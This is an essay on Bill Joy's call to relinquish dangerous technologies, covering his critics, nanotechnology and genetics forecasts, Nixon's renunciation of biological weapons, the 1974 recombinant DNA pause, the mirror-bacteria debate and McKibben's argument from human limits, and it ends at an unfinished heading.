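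Brown and Duguid call warnings like Joy's "self-unfulfilling prophecies". Thomas Malthus predicted that population growth would outrun the food supply, and by his figures the population would have grown 256-fold by 2000. It grew about sixfold, while farming became more productive and families became smaller. Brown and Duguid suggest that Malthus helped prevent the disaster by warning of it. But if societies escape disasters by acting on warnings, they have a reason to act on Joy's. Relinquishment would itself be the kind of social response they accuse him of overlooking.

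They also argue that nothing replicates independently of its surroundings. An invasive seaweed was spreading off France and California because it had found a suitable habitat without predators. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its means of spreading, and people can make its environment less hospitable through sanitation and infection tracking. These points make extinction by plague less likely, but a disease could still kill a large share of humanity before it died out. Social responses also take time. Opposition to nuclear power grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which almost everyone survived.

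Brown and Duguid's least successful predictions were about machines. Although they had warned against extrapolating from a technology's successes, they assumed that machines would keep failing at what they had failed at so far. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the linguistic competence of a five-year-old. They also cited a poll at a robotics conference in 2000, where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. By 2026, machines that learn from data were holding fluent conversations.

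### Regulation instead of relinquishment

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Hartford, accepted that the threats were real but called relinquishment quixotic. Hughes (2007) argued in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that governments would never ban technologies with such valuable peaceful uses. A complete ban on work with dangerous pathogens would hold back vaccines, leaving people exposed to natural epidemics and to countries that broke the ban. New technologies might also protect humanity from asteroids, so renouncing them could be riskier over several decades than continuing to develop them.

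Hughes wanted international agencies with powers of inspection, backed by sanctions and ultimately military force. He followed a proposal by the biologist George Church under which manufacturers would fit DNA synthesisers with electronic locators, program them not to make dangerous pathogens and sell them only to approved laboratories. Satellites would scan for the heat given off by runaway nanomachines.

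This plan faces much the same obstacle as Joy's. Hughes reports that the United States and the Soviet Union both refused to give inspectors unrestricted access to their biological laboratories, yet his own regime would have to be more invasive than nuclear inspection. He thought it would be pointless to look for an AI "facility" and that AI would have to be monitored across the world's computer networks. That judgement no longer holds up well, because developers now train leading models in large data centres. Regulation does have one advantage over a ban, because firms would give up less and so have less reason to cheat.

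By the time Hughes wrote, Joy had moved some way towards regulation himself. In an article for the Washington Post he proposed an oath for scientists and corporate leaders, an international body to examine dangers in public, and stricter liability, so that companies would have to insure against the harm they might cause. His fourth proposal was international control of technologies too dangerous to sell, and his fifth was relinquishment of those so dangerous that it would be better if nobody ever had them.

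The physicist Freeman Dyson quoted this list in a February 2003 essay for The New York Review of Books, where he recalled debating Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos two years earlier. Joy took an extreme position in favour of precaution, and Dyson, by request, took the opposite extreme to make the debate interesting. Dyson agreed that the dangers were real but objected to the last two measures, which he regarded as censorship of scientific inquiry. He defined the precautionary principle as a rule that people must prohibit any action that carries a risk of major disaster, whatever its benefits. He preferred to weigh risks against benefits and to count lost freedom among the harms of a ban.

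Dyson supported his view with John Milton's *Areopagitica*, a 1644 argument against the licensing of books. During the religious wars of that century, books could get people killed, and nobody could undo their influence. Milton still thought that the authorities should punish a book only after it had done harm. Dyson suggested reading "experiment" for "book". But no book of the 1640s could have killed everyone, and punishing an experiment afterwards is useless if it has.

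Dyson accepts some restrictions in advance. He praises biologists for adopting guidelines in the 1970s that forbade the most dangerous gene-splicing experiments outright. He seems to oppose censorship by a public authority, and by 2003 Joy partly agreed. Joy told Reiss that he was not asking the government to control research, and that scientific communities had to police themselves.

Dyson also has a good answer to More's objection about people who refuse to comply. The Soviet Union had extensively violated the 1972 ban on biological weapons, and nobody could verify compliance. Dyson still thought the world was much better off with the ban, because without it countries would have no legal grounds to complain when they discovered a weapons programme.

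### Nanotechnology without gray goo

Joy thought it quite likely that a breakthrough within 20 years would lead to assemblers, molecular machines able to build almost anything, but nobody had built one by 2020.

Specialists had doubted the gray goo scenario from early on. Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, describes months of depression at the thought of it, before enthusiasts in Silicon Valley discovered that such replicators were harder to design than they had thought. Hughes cites the researcher Robert Freitas's estimate that nanorobots could consume the Earth's living matter in about a week. But Freitas also found that they would probably starve, burn themselves up or grow slowly enough for people to take countermeasures.

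The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, argued that assemblers were impossible. In Scientific American in 2001, he wrote that an assembler would have to control all the atoms around the site of a chemical reaction. Its "fingers", also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to a finger and not come off where the assembler needed it.

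In an exchange published by Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, and enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules in living cells. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that Drexler had not explained the chemistry of a machine that worked without water. Cells prove that molecular machinery can replicate, but not that a dry, general-purpose assembler would work, and for that Drexler had calculations and simulations but no device.

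In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler offered a different reason not to fear gray goo. In "Safe exponential manufacturing", published in the journal Nanotechnology, they argued that industry would not need free-living replicators. Molecular tools could sit in fixed positions inside a desktop factory and make products, including parts for another factory. The tools could not escape and multiply, because they would depend on the factory for power, materials and instructions. Anyone who wanted a replicator that could live off the biosphere would have to design it deliberately, which would be very difficult. If they are right, gray goo is unlikely to arise by accident, but Joy's worry about malicious people remains.

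The Foresight guidelines have therefore not had a serious test. Brown and Duguid note that the institute followed the example of the US National Institutes of Health, which had issued rules for recombinant DNA. But biologists were restricting experiments they could already perform, whereas nobody knew how to build the machines that nanotechnologists were giving up.

The US government chose to speed up nanotechnology. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. Congress also asked the National Research Council to consider whether self-replicating machines and their release into the environment needed guidelines. The watchdog group ETC wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until someone had investigated its safety. In 2007 Hughes judged that Joy's call for relinquishment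 had had little effect on policy.

### Genetics and robotics up to 2026

Joy's forecasts were more accurate for genetics. Hughes recounts that in 2001 Australian researchers trying to develop a viral contraceptive for mice reported making a mousepox virus that killed all the mice it infected. In 2002 an American team announced that it had built poliovirus from its published sequence, and in 2018 Canadian researchers reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered commercially. Genetics has also brought benefits, including the gene-editing method CRISPR, which doctors now use to treat sickle-cell disease. Nobody has shown that an engineered pathogen has caused mass deaths, although the origin of the virus behind Covid-19 remains in dispute. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory,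 who had specialist training and access to the bacteria. So far knowledge alone has not been enough to carry out such an attack, but the necessary equipment and expertise could become easier to obtain.

In robotics, Joy's forecast of a millionfold gain in computing power by 2030 looks roughly right. A desktop processor in 2000 could perform at most a few billion calculations a second. A leading AI chip of 2025 performs more than two thousand trillion, several hundred thousand times as many, though at lower precision. Joy expected the gains to come from molecular electronics, which he thought would become enormously lucrative by 2010, but they came from silicon chips that perform many calculations at once. He had become more cautious by 2003, when he told Reiss that Moore's law might end around 2014.

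It is not yet clear whether an intelligent robot will exist by 2030, the date Joy gave. AI systems can already do long programming tasks, but robots are less capable in the physical world. According to GeekWire, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in August 2026 that robots able to do physical jobs were a couple of years away. In an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said addressing the risks of AI should be the world's top priority.

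Brown and Duguid doubted Joy's "small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species, and so far they have been right. A robot that copied itself from raw materials would need mines, refineries and chip factories, and people still run them all. Software is much easier to copy. Joy treated replication on a computer network as a nuisance, but anyone who obtains the weights of a trained AI model can duplicate the whole system without building a machine.

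### What Joy did next

Joy left Sun in September 2003. He told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written and that very few of the criticisms were well considered. Investors were still putting money into genomics, nanotechnology and robotics, he said, "because they don't have to pay the bill" if something goes wrong. He had written two manuscripts for a book to follow the essay. The first was a wake-up call, which he no longer thought people needed. He held back the second because he was not satisfied with his own prescriptions.

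In October 2005, Joy and Kurzweil objected in the New York Times to the US Department of Health and Human Services putting the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus online. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, which had killed 50 million people. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005), in a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2005), called publication "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They thought it would be easier to make and release the virus from its genetic data than to build an atomic bomb from a design, because it would not require plutonium or enriched uranium.

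Kurzweil and Joy asked scientific organisations for international agreements to limit such publications. They also wanted a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological viruses, according to the Foresight Institute. Both men had shifted a little to reach this fine-grained relinquishment. Kurzweil accepted a restriction on knowledge, while Joy, who had dismissed shields against GNR as unachievable, supported a large defensive programme.

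The federal advisory board on biosecurity had already backed publication, judging that the research would help people prepare for a pandemic. The genome has been public for 21 years without any known attack. This suggests the virus is harder to exploit than Kurzweil and Joy feared, but it does not show that publishing the genome was safe, since a single successful attack could kill millions.

Joy joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005 and invested in clean energy. This was consistent with his essay, which did not propose giving up technology in general. But he did not think better technology would be enough. In a TED talk quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, he said technology could help with education, the environment and pandemics, but "you can't solve a problem with the management of technology with more technology".

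Joy has apparently said little in public about AI since 2023. The Lifeboat Foundation's *50 Years of Advancements* reproduces his abstract for a talk at Berkeley on computing from 1975 to 2025 and beyond. In the abstract, he promises some thoughts on managing technology and on the future of AI computing, but does not call for relinquishment. The accompanying biography describes him as an investor in Nodra.AI and an unpaid adviser to the company.

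## Biological weapons, recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria: three cases where work stopped

Governments and scientists have sometimes given up promising technologies in biology, which Joy's critics doubted they would ever do. These halts were not always complete or lasting. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and molecular biologists suspended some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. Since 2024, scientists who once hoped to build mirror bacteria have been urging that no one build them.

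### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

By the late 1960s the United States had been developing biological weapons for about 25 years, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland. On 25 November 1969, after a review by his national security staff, President Richard Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare and confined American research to defensive work such as immunisation. Early in 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its stockpile between 1971 and 1973.

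Nixon's advisers gave him mostly practical reasons. Germs take days to disable an enemy, their effects depend on the weather, and an epidemic could reach the attacker's own side. The United States could also deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that he would respond to a germ attack with nuclear bombs. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who lobbied the national security adviser Henry Kissinger, was more worried that once American scientists had worked out how to make such weapons, poorer countries could copy them cheaply and threaten American cities.

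The arguments that the weapons were useless and that other countries might copy them are compatible if the weapons added little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons but a great deal to the power of a country without them. Copying would matter little if the weapons were useless to everyone, but trials in the Pacific during the 1960s, in which aircraft released live agents upwind of caged monkeys on barges, had suggested that a biological attack could infect people over a very large area. The decision also won Nixon credit while critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, though he did not give up either of them.

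The renunciation cleared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether an agent is legal therefore depends largely on its purpose, since the same anthrax culture could supply a vaccine laboratory or a weapons plant. The ban is permanent, although any party may withdraw on three months' notice. Defensive research continued, so states kept their knowledge of the weapons they gave up.

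Nixon justified his decision largely on grounds of risk, warning of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The convention's preamble also states that using biological weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". This is a moral objection to a way of killing, but not quite an ethic of limits, since nobody was arguing that people should stay vulnerable to disease.

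### The Soviet programme and Joy's example

The convention has no inspectorate. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected their draft. It argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial secrets and US biodefence work.

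The Soviet Union was one of the three governments formally entrusted with the treaty. Within about two years of signing it, the Soviet leadership had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that developed weapons. According to Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, the whole Soviet programme came to employ tens of thousands of people and could produce smallpox virus by the tonne. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed that the Americans were hiding their programme.

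In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson at first found their explanation plausible. Even with his expertise, he needed more than a decade and a change of government in Moscow before his team could map the victims' movements and show that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it, but the United States and Britain never gained access to Russia's military laboratories.

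Joy called the American decision a shining example of relinquishment but left out the Soviet breach. The example still shows that a powerful state can give up a whole class of weapons out of self-interest, without waiting for its rivals. The decision made sense even though the Soviet Union cheated, because American security depended on nuclear weapons, not on Soviet good faith. But the example does not show that rivals will follow, or that a treaty can restrain a government that wants the weapons.

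Joy also accepted the advisers' view that others could easily copy biological weapons, but that view now looks overstated. The Soviet programme needed an enormous workforce. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building but caused no known cases of the disease, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain.

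### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a much simpler way of splicing genes into bacteria. Many laboratories could use it, so Berg's restraint no longer offered much protection.

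In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg's group asked researchers to wait until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Nobody had the power to enforce the request, but laboratories appear to have complied.

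About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. The science writer Stephen Ornes writes in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) that people often remember the meeting too fondly. The historian Luis Campos told him that it was "incredibly messy and human", with Nobel laureates on both sides, and that participants began to set guidelines only after lawyers raised the question of liability.

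The participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, turned this principle into rules in June 1976. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed facility with airlocks. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria, and for one grade of experiment no more than one in a hundred million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. The prohibitions that Dyson later praised covered only a few experiments, such as cloning genes for the most potent toxins.

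The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Specialists had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to cause an epidemic. Researchers also tested the danger directly in a high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, the former centre of the weapons programme. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The DNA proved far less infectious in this form than as part of the virus. In the decades since, no recombinant organism is known to have caused the kind of epidemic that Berg's group feared.

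The 1974 halt was a moratorium, not relinquishment, because the scientists who called it wanted to use recombinant DNA and specified the conditions for resuming. For most experiments it lasted about seven months. They called it solely because of the estimated risk. The organisers of the Asilomar meeting kept biological warfare and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, so nobody there had to decide whether some uses would be wrong even if they were safe. Soviet scientists attended while their government was beginning to apply the new genetics to weapons, which the pause in open research did nothing to stop.

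### Why mirror bacteria might escape natural defences

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two mirror-image forms that cannot be superimposed, like left and right hands. Louis Pasteur discovered this in the late 1840s when he sorted crystals of a tartaric acid salt under a microscope and found that some leaned left and others right. The two forms of a molecule contain the same atoms in the same order but can behave differently in the body. Zadeh recounts in *The Doomsday Organism* that one form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway.

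Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the mirror image of every such molecule. Its molecules would fit one another as well as those of an ordinary bacterium do, but they would often fail to fit the molecules of other organisms. People would have to build a mirror bacterium, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules of existing life at once.

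An immune response begins when cells use chiral receptors to recognise an invader. Other cells then cut up the invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy body usually clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply in the blood and organs. They would not need to adapt to a particular host, so the same strain might kill people, animals and plants.

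Outside the body, viruses called phages normally limit bacterial populations. A phage uses a bacterium's machinery to copy itself, but a mirror bacterium's machinery could not read the phage's DNA. Many microbes that eat bacteria might also be unable to digest mirror ones. Mirror bacteria would have less food, since most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness. But *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think enough of these exist in soil, water and animal bodies to sustain a mirror version.

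### From a research goal to a warning

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but few biologists noticed. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no specialist in immunology or infectious disease was in the room. The foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group that wanted "to design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Chinese and European funders supported related work.

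Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who shared the American grant, told the New York Times that a mirror cell would have been "a second tree of life" (Zimmer 2024). The alarm came from Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist studying biosecurity with funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks. In 2022 Esvelt took his worries about mirror life to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who could not find one either. Adamala, Glass and others then spent much of 2023 and 2024 trying to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence, and changed their minds when they could not.

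The group published its conclusions in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. The article had 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates and, by Zadeh's count, 16 members of national academies. Some of the 38 had considered creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal. Because these scientists had a professional interest in finding the project safe, their reversal carries some weight, though it doesn't prove that they are right about the biology.

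Adamala and colleagues asked governments and institutions not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and asked funders not to pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, since either would bring others too close to creating mirror bacteria. They suggested that authorities consider monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components. They proposed no new restrictions on smaller mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and they wanted most research on synthetic cells of normal handedness to continue.

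The restrictions would apply "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The proposed prohibition is therefore conditional on a risk estimate, and its authors' past ambitions suggest that some of them would gladly build a mirror cell if it were safe. Esvelt told Ornes that the work should pause, perhaps indefinitely, because no small economic gain was worth risking humanity's whole future.

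The biologists at Asilomar relied on containment, but Adamala and colleagues reject it for mirror bacteria. Scientists could make a mirror strain depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard. Once the strain existed, someone could also deliberately remove the safeguard or repeat the method without it. Treatments might protect some people, but nobody could treat all the wild animals and plants at risk.

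### How good the evidence is

Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so the case against building one rests on experiments with separate molecules and reasoning about how a whole organism would behave. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks this evidence is weak. He told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that short mirror proteins had provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be less virulent than drug-resistant pathogens.

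WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) is less optimistic about treatment. It says that some existing antibiotics might work and that scientists could develop new drugs and vaccines, but that making and distributing them quickly would be very difficult. In any case, antibiotics would not save forests or wild animals. Perrin's evidence on immune responses is more important, because it challenges the first step of the argument.

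In a *Nature* article, Zhu (2025), the Westlake University biologist Ting Zhu suggests that a whole mirror bacterium might also be easier to recognise than its separate proteins. Bacteria carry sugar chains called glycans, whose handedness varies more in nature than that of proteins or DNA, so immune systems already encounter both forms. By contrast, Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh who signed the warning, lost his initial confidence that mammals could make antibodies against any shape when he considered the earlier stages of the response, in which immune cells have to detect the invader and take hold of it.

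Researchers can test parts of this dispute without building a mirror organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, is offering grants for experiments on immune responses and antibiotics. Its computer simulations suggested that few existing antibiotics would work. Early laboratory results are less helpful. Kleinman and colleagues concluded in *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* that the immune system recognises mirror peptides poorly. A reviewer objected that the normal versions of the peptides had not produced a measurable response either, so the comparison could not show that handedness caused the poor recognition.

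Some uncertainty will remain no matter how many molecules researchers test, because they could learn how mirror bacteria spread only by studying living ones. Experiments could make the danger look smaller, but they may never provide strong enough evidence to lift the prohibition.

### Where to draw the line

Zhu agrees that prohibiting the creation of dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, but he objects to restricting basic research so far in advance. His laboratory took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest yet reported, and a bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components. Nobody can yet assemble a self-replicating cell even from natural parts. Zhu proposes using the first such cell as a checkpoint, because he thinks there would still be time to regulate mirror cells after that.

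His timetable assumes that the mirror parts will still be missing at the checkpoint. Sebastian Oehm, a signatory who runs a company developing mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that a mirror cell needs both ingredients and a recipe. Chemists are working on the ingredients while biologists work on the recipe with normal cells. If both succeed at about the same time, the interval that Zhu relies on could be short. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which the research organisation RAND published in November, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) put mirror life 10 to 30 years away.

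Zhu also compares early restrictions to banning molecular cloning long before it produced insulin. Biologists halted part of that work in 1974, and four years later bacteria were making human insulin. The short moratorium evidently did little harm, but Zhu's comparison is a stronger argument against a ban that nobody knows how to end.

The main disagreement is over the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a working mirror version could produce mirror proteins far faster than chemists can. Adamala regards it as a natural place to stop, because the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016 and expects it to speed up drug discovery. He says his version could make only small proteins. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas ranks mirror life about 382nd among threats to humanity, but he suggested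 that the ribosome might be a red line, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of a September 2025 workshop.

Oehm thinks mirror life is easier to deal with than most dangerous technologies, because mirror molecules are useful and fairly safe, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful. Von Neumann thought this kind of separation was impossible. But Oehm warns against setting the limit just before the final step, where one small breach could be disastrous, and an earlier limit would prohibit some of the useful research.

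### What funders and international bodies did

In early 2025, participants at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar wrote an appeal asking that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders said they would not support research leading to a mirror organism. Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises donors on science, published its own statement refusing such support in November 2025. Britain's public research funder took the milder step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

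UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief, *Mirror Life*, which calls for governments to agree on red lines, perhaps through a dedicated global forum, well before anyone can build a mirror organism. Neither body can require laboratories to comply. In February Ireland reported no sign of a formal moratorium, and in July the biosecurity specialist Paul-Enguerrand Fady was still proposing one as a first step.

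Some experts want to ban mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention already covers biological agents of any origin if a state intends them as weapons. But it would not stop a company from making a mirror bacterium to manufacture drugs, because that purpose is peaceful. Governments would need a new rule for such cases, or legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may sell. One proposal would keep short sequences legal and forbid anything approaching a whole genome.

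"Confronting risks of mirror life", the *Science* article, suggests that nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria. That may well be right, since the work would be expensive and the field is small, but no inspectors are checking. Much of the public discussion also depends on a few organisations. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for Esvelt's early research and helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Several of the article's signatories founded the Dialogues Fund, which asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. The Academies still heard a wide range of views, and many participants stressed how much evidence was missing.

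### What it cost to stop

The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons because it kept its nuclear deterrent and its defensive research. Nixon had part of Fort Detrick converted into a cancer research centre. Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons, but they distrusted the American renunciation, and they could sign the Biological Weapons Convention without giving anything up because nobody would inspect them.

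Abandoning recombinant DNA would have deprived molecular biologists of the most powerful new tool in their field. They could more easily defer a few experiments for several months, especially as public funders paid for most of the work and few companies yet depended on it. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the company that developed bacterial insulin, until 1976. Had the halt come two or three years later, investors as well as scientists would have resisted it.

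Mirror bacteria have no users or investors, and chemists can make mirror molecules without them. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) see a rare opportunity to stop a global threat before it exists. Scientists such as Glass gave up a cherished project and learned that 20 years of work on synthetic cells might help somebody cause a catastrophe. Scientists would lose more if the prohibition extended further back into ordinary research. A ban on whole mirror cells would barely affect Zhu's laboratory, but a ban on mirror ribosomes would end a project it has pursued for ten years.

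## Bill McKibben's "Enough" and the argument from human limits

In *Enough* (2003), the American environmentalist Bill McKibben opposed inheritable genetic engineering, advanced robotics and nanotechnology, roughly the fields that had alarmed Joy. He opposed them even if they worked exactly as promised, whereas the scientists who oppose mirror bacteria would reconsider if the danger proved much smaller than they fear. Joy had appealed to humility alongside his estimates of risk, but McKibben made human limits his main argument. He thought each of these technologies could carry people past a point of no return, beyond which their lives would lose meaning.

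### Effort, death and an unchosen start

McKibben begins with a marathon he ran in middle age. Finishing it mattered to him because he had done the training and run the distance with his own body. A runner whose parents had bought her genes for extra red blood cells could never be sure how much of her time was her own achievement. McKibben expects the same doubt about any trait parents might select, such as musical talent or a cheerful temperament. A child can rebel against her upbringing, but an engineered child might wonder whether her wish to rebel was part of the design.

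McKibben disputes supporters' claim that genetic enhancement would give people more choice. He calls these "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of", a line quoted in *Enough Already*, a hostile review in the libertarian magazine Reason. He argues that parents would lose their freedom first, because a child they left unenhanced would have to compete with enhanced classmates. Later generations would then live with genes their ancestors had picked. The competition would also have no natural end, since a child with the best genes available one year would be out of date a few years later.

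He also thinks that people need to die, because someone with endless time would never have to choose one thing over another, and no moment would be the right one for anything. Earlier inventions such as the car weakened people's ties to their families and neighbourhoods. McKibben thinks these inventions gave people freedom in return and left the self intact, but that genetic engineering would threaten the self too.

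McKibben therefore wants rich societies to declare that they have reached the "enough point". The Christian Science Monitor's *'Please, sir, could I have less?'* quotes the end of his appeal: "Enough intelligence. Enough capability. Enough." He accepts medicine, including gene therapy that treats a sick person without changing that person's descendants. He would draw the line where people pass, in his publisher's phrase, "from born to made".

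The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta complicates McKibben's marathon example. Mäntyranta won three Olympic gold medals in the 1960s, and he had a rare inherited mutation that gave him far more red blood cells than his rivals. Few people would say that his victories belonged to somebody else. An unearned advantage evidently does not spoil an achievement, so McKibben must also claim that it matters whether another person chose the advantage. That is plausible, but parents also choose to put a three-year-old on skis, and skiing lessons may shape a child as much as a gene does. McKibben's best answer is that the child can give up skiing but not the gene.

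McKibben extends the argument to machines, saying that human effort would have no purpose if robots could do every job better than people and nanotechnology could make any product for almost nothing. He seems to be only partly right. People still play chess in enormous numbers because they enjoy competing with each other, even though the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But a researcher looking for a cure wants the cure to exist, and she has much less reason to spend 20 years on it if a machine can find it in an afternoon. The parts of his argument about death and an unchosen start in life don't apply to machines, unless people use the machines to redesign themselves.

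The evangelical theologian Russell Moore (2007), in *Enough Is Not Enough*, had expected to disagree with McKibben, whom he called "something of a 1960s hippie", but found himself saying "Amen". McKibben returned to AI and genetic engineering in his 2019 book *Falter*. According to The Christian Century's *Unrigging the human game*, his advice in the book is to stop playing to win and start playing to keep the game going. This argument is partly about survival, so by 2019 he was relying less on limits alone.

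### Can a society decide that it has enough?

McKibben's most persuasive example of restraint is the Amish, a Christian people in North America who decide collectively which technologies to use. Each church district considers how a device would affect family and community life. Many districts allow a telephone in a shed at the end of the lane but not in the house, and let members ride in cars but not own them. Sociologists such as Donald Kraybill have documented these decisions in detail. The Amish have survived under these limits and now number about 400,000, because they have large families and most of their children choose to join the church.

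However, the Amish give up only the use of technologies that other people have developed. They go to modern hospitals, and a clinic in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, uses genetic testing to treat the inherited diseases common among them. Anyone who dislikes the rules can leave. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would have to bind people who disagreed with it and had nowhere else to go.

Writers on technological restraint often cite Japan as a country that largely gave up firearms. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin described how the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought gunmaking under central control and cut orders until the samurai had gone back to the sword. Perrin thought the change came partly from the warriors' attachment to swords and their dislike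 of a weapon that let a peasant kill a nobleman.

Specialists in Japanese history have mostly rejected this account. David Howell showed in 2009 that farmers kept large numbers of guns throughout the Tokugawa period to protect their crops from boar and deer. Armies bought fewer guns because they had stopped fighting. After a rebellion ended in 1638, Japan went more than two centuries without a major war. When Western warships arrived in the 1850s, Japan's rulers rearmed quickly. The case suggests that a military technology can stagnate where a government has no serious rivals, but it does not show that a society decided it had enough.

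McKibben admits, according to The Christian Science Monitor, that only authoritarian governments have had even modest success in denying progress. This is awkward for someone who defends freedom of choice, and it looks too pessimistic about the technology that worried him most. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries, many of them democracies, that prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke with this general restraint, announcing the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. But the bans do not prove that people accept McKibben's reasons, because editing an embryo is still medically risky, which could also explain them.

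### Jonas, Sandel and Dupuy

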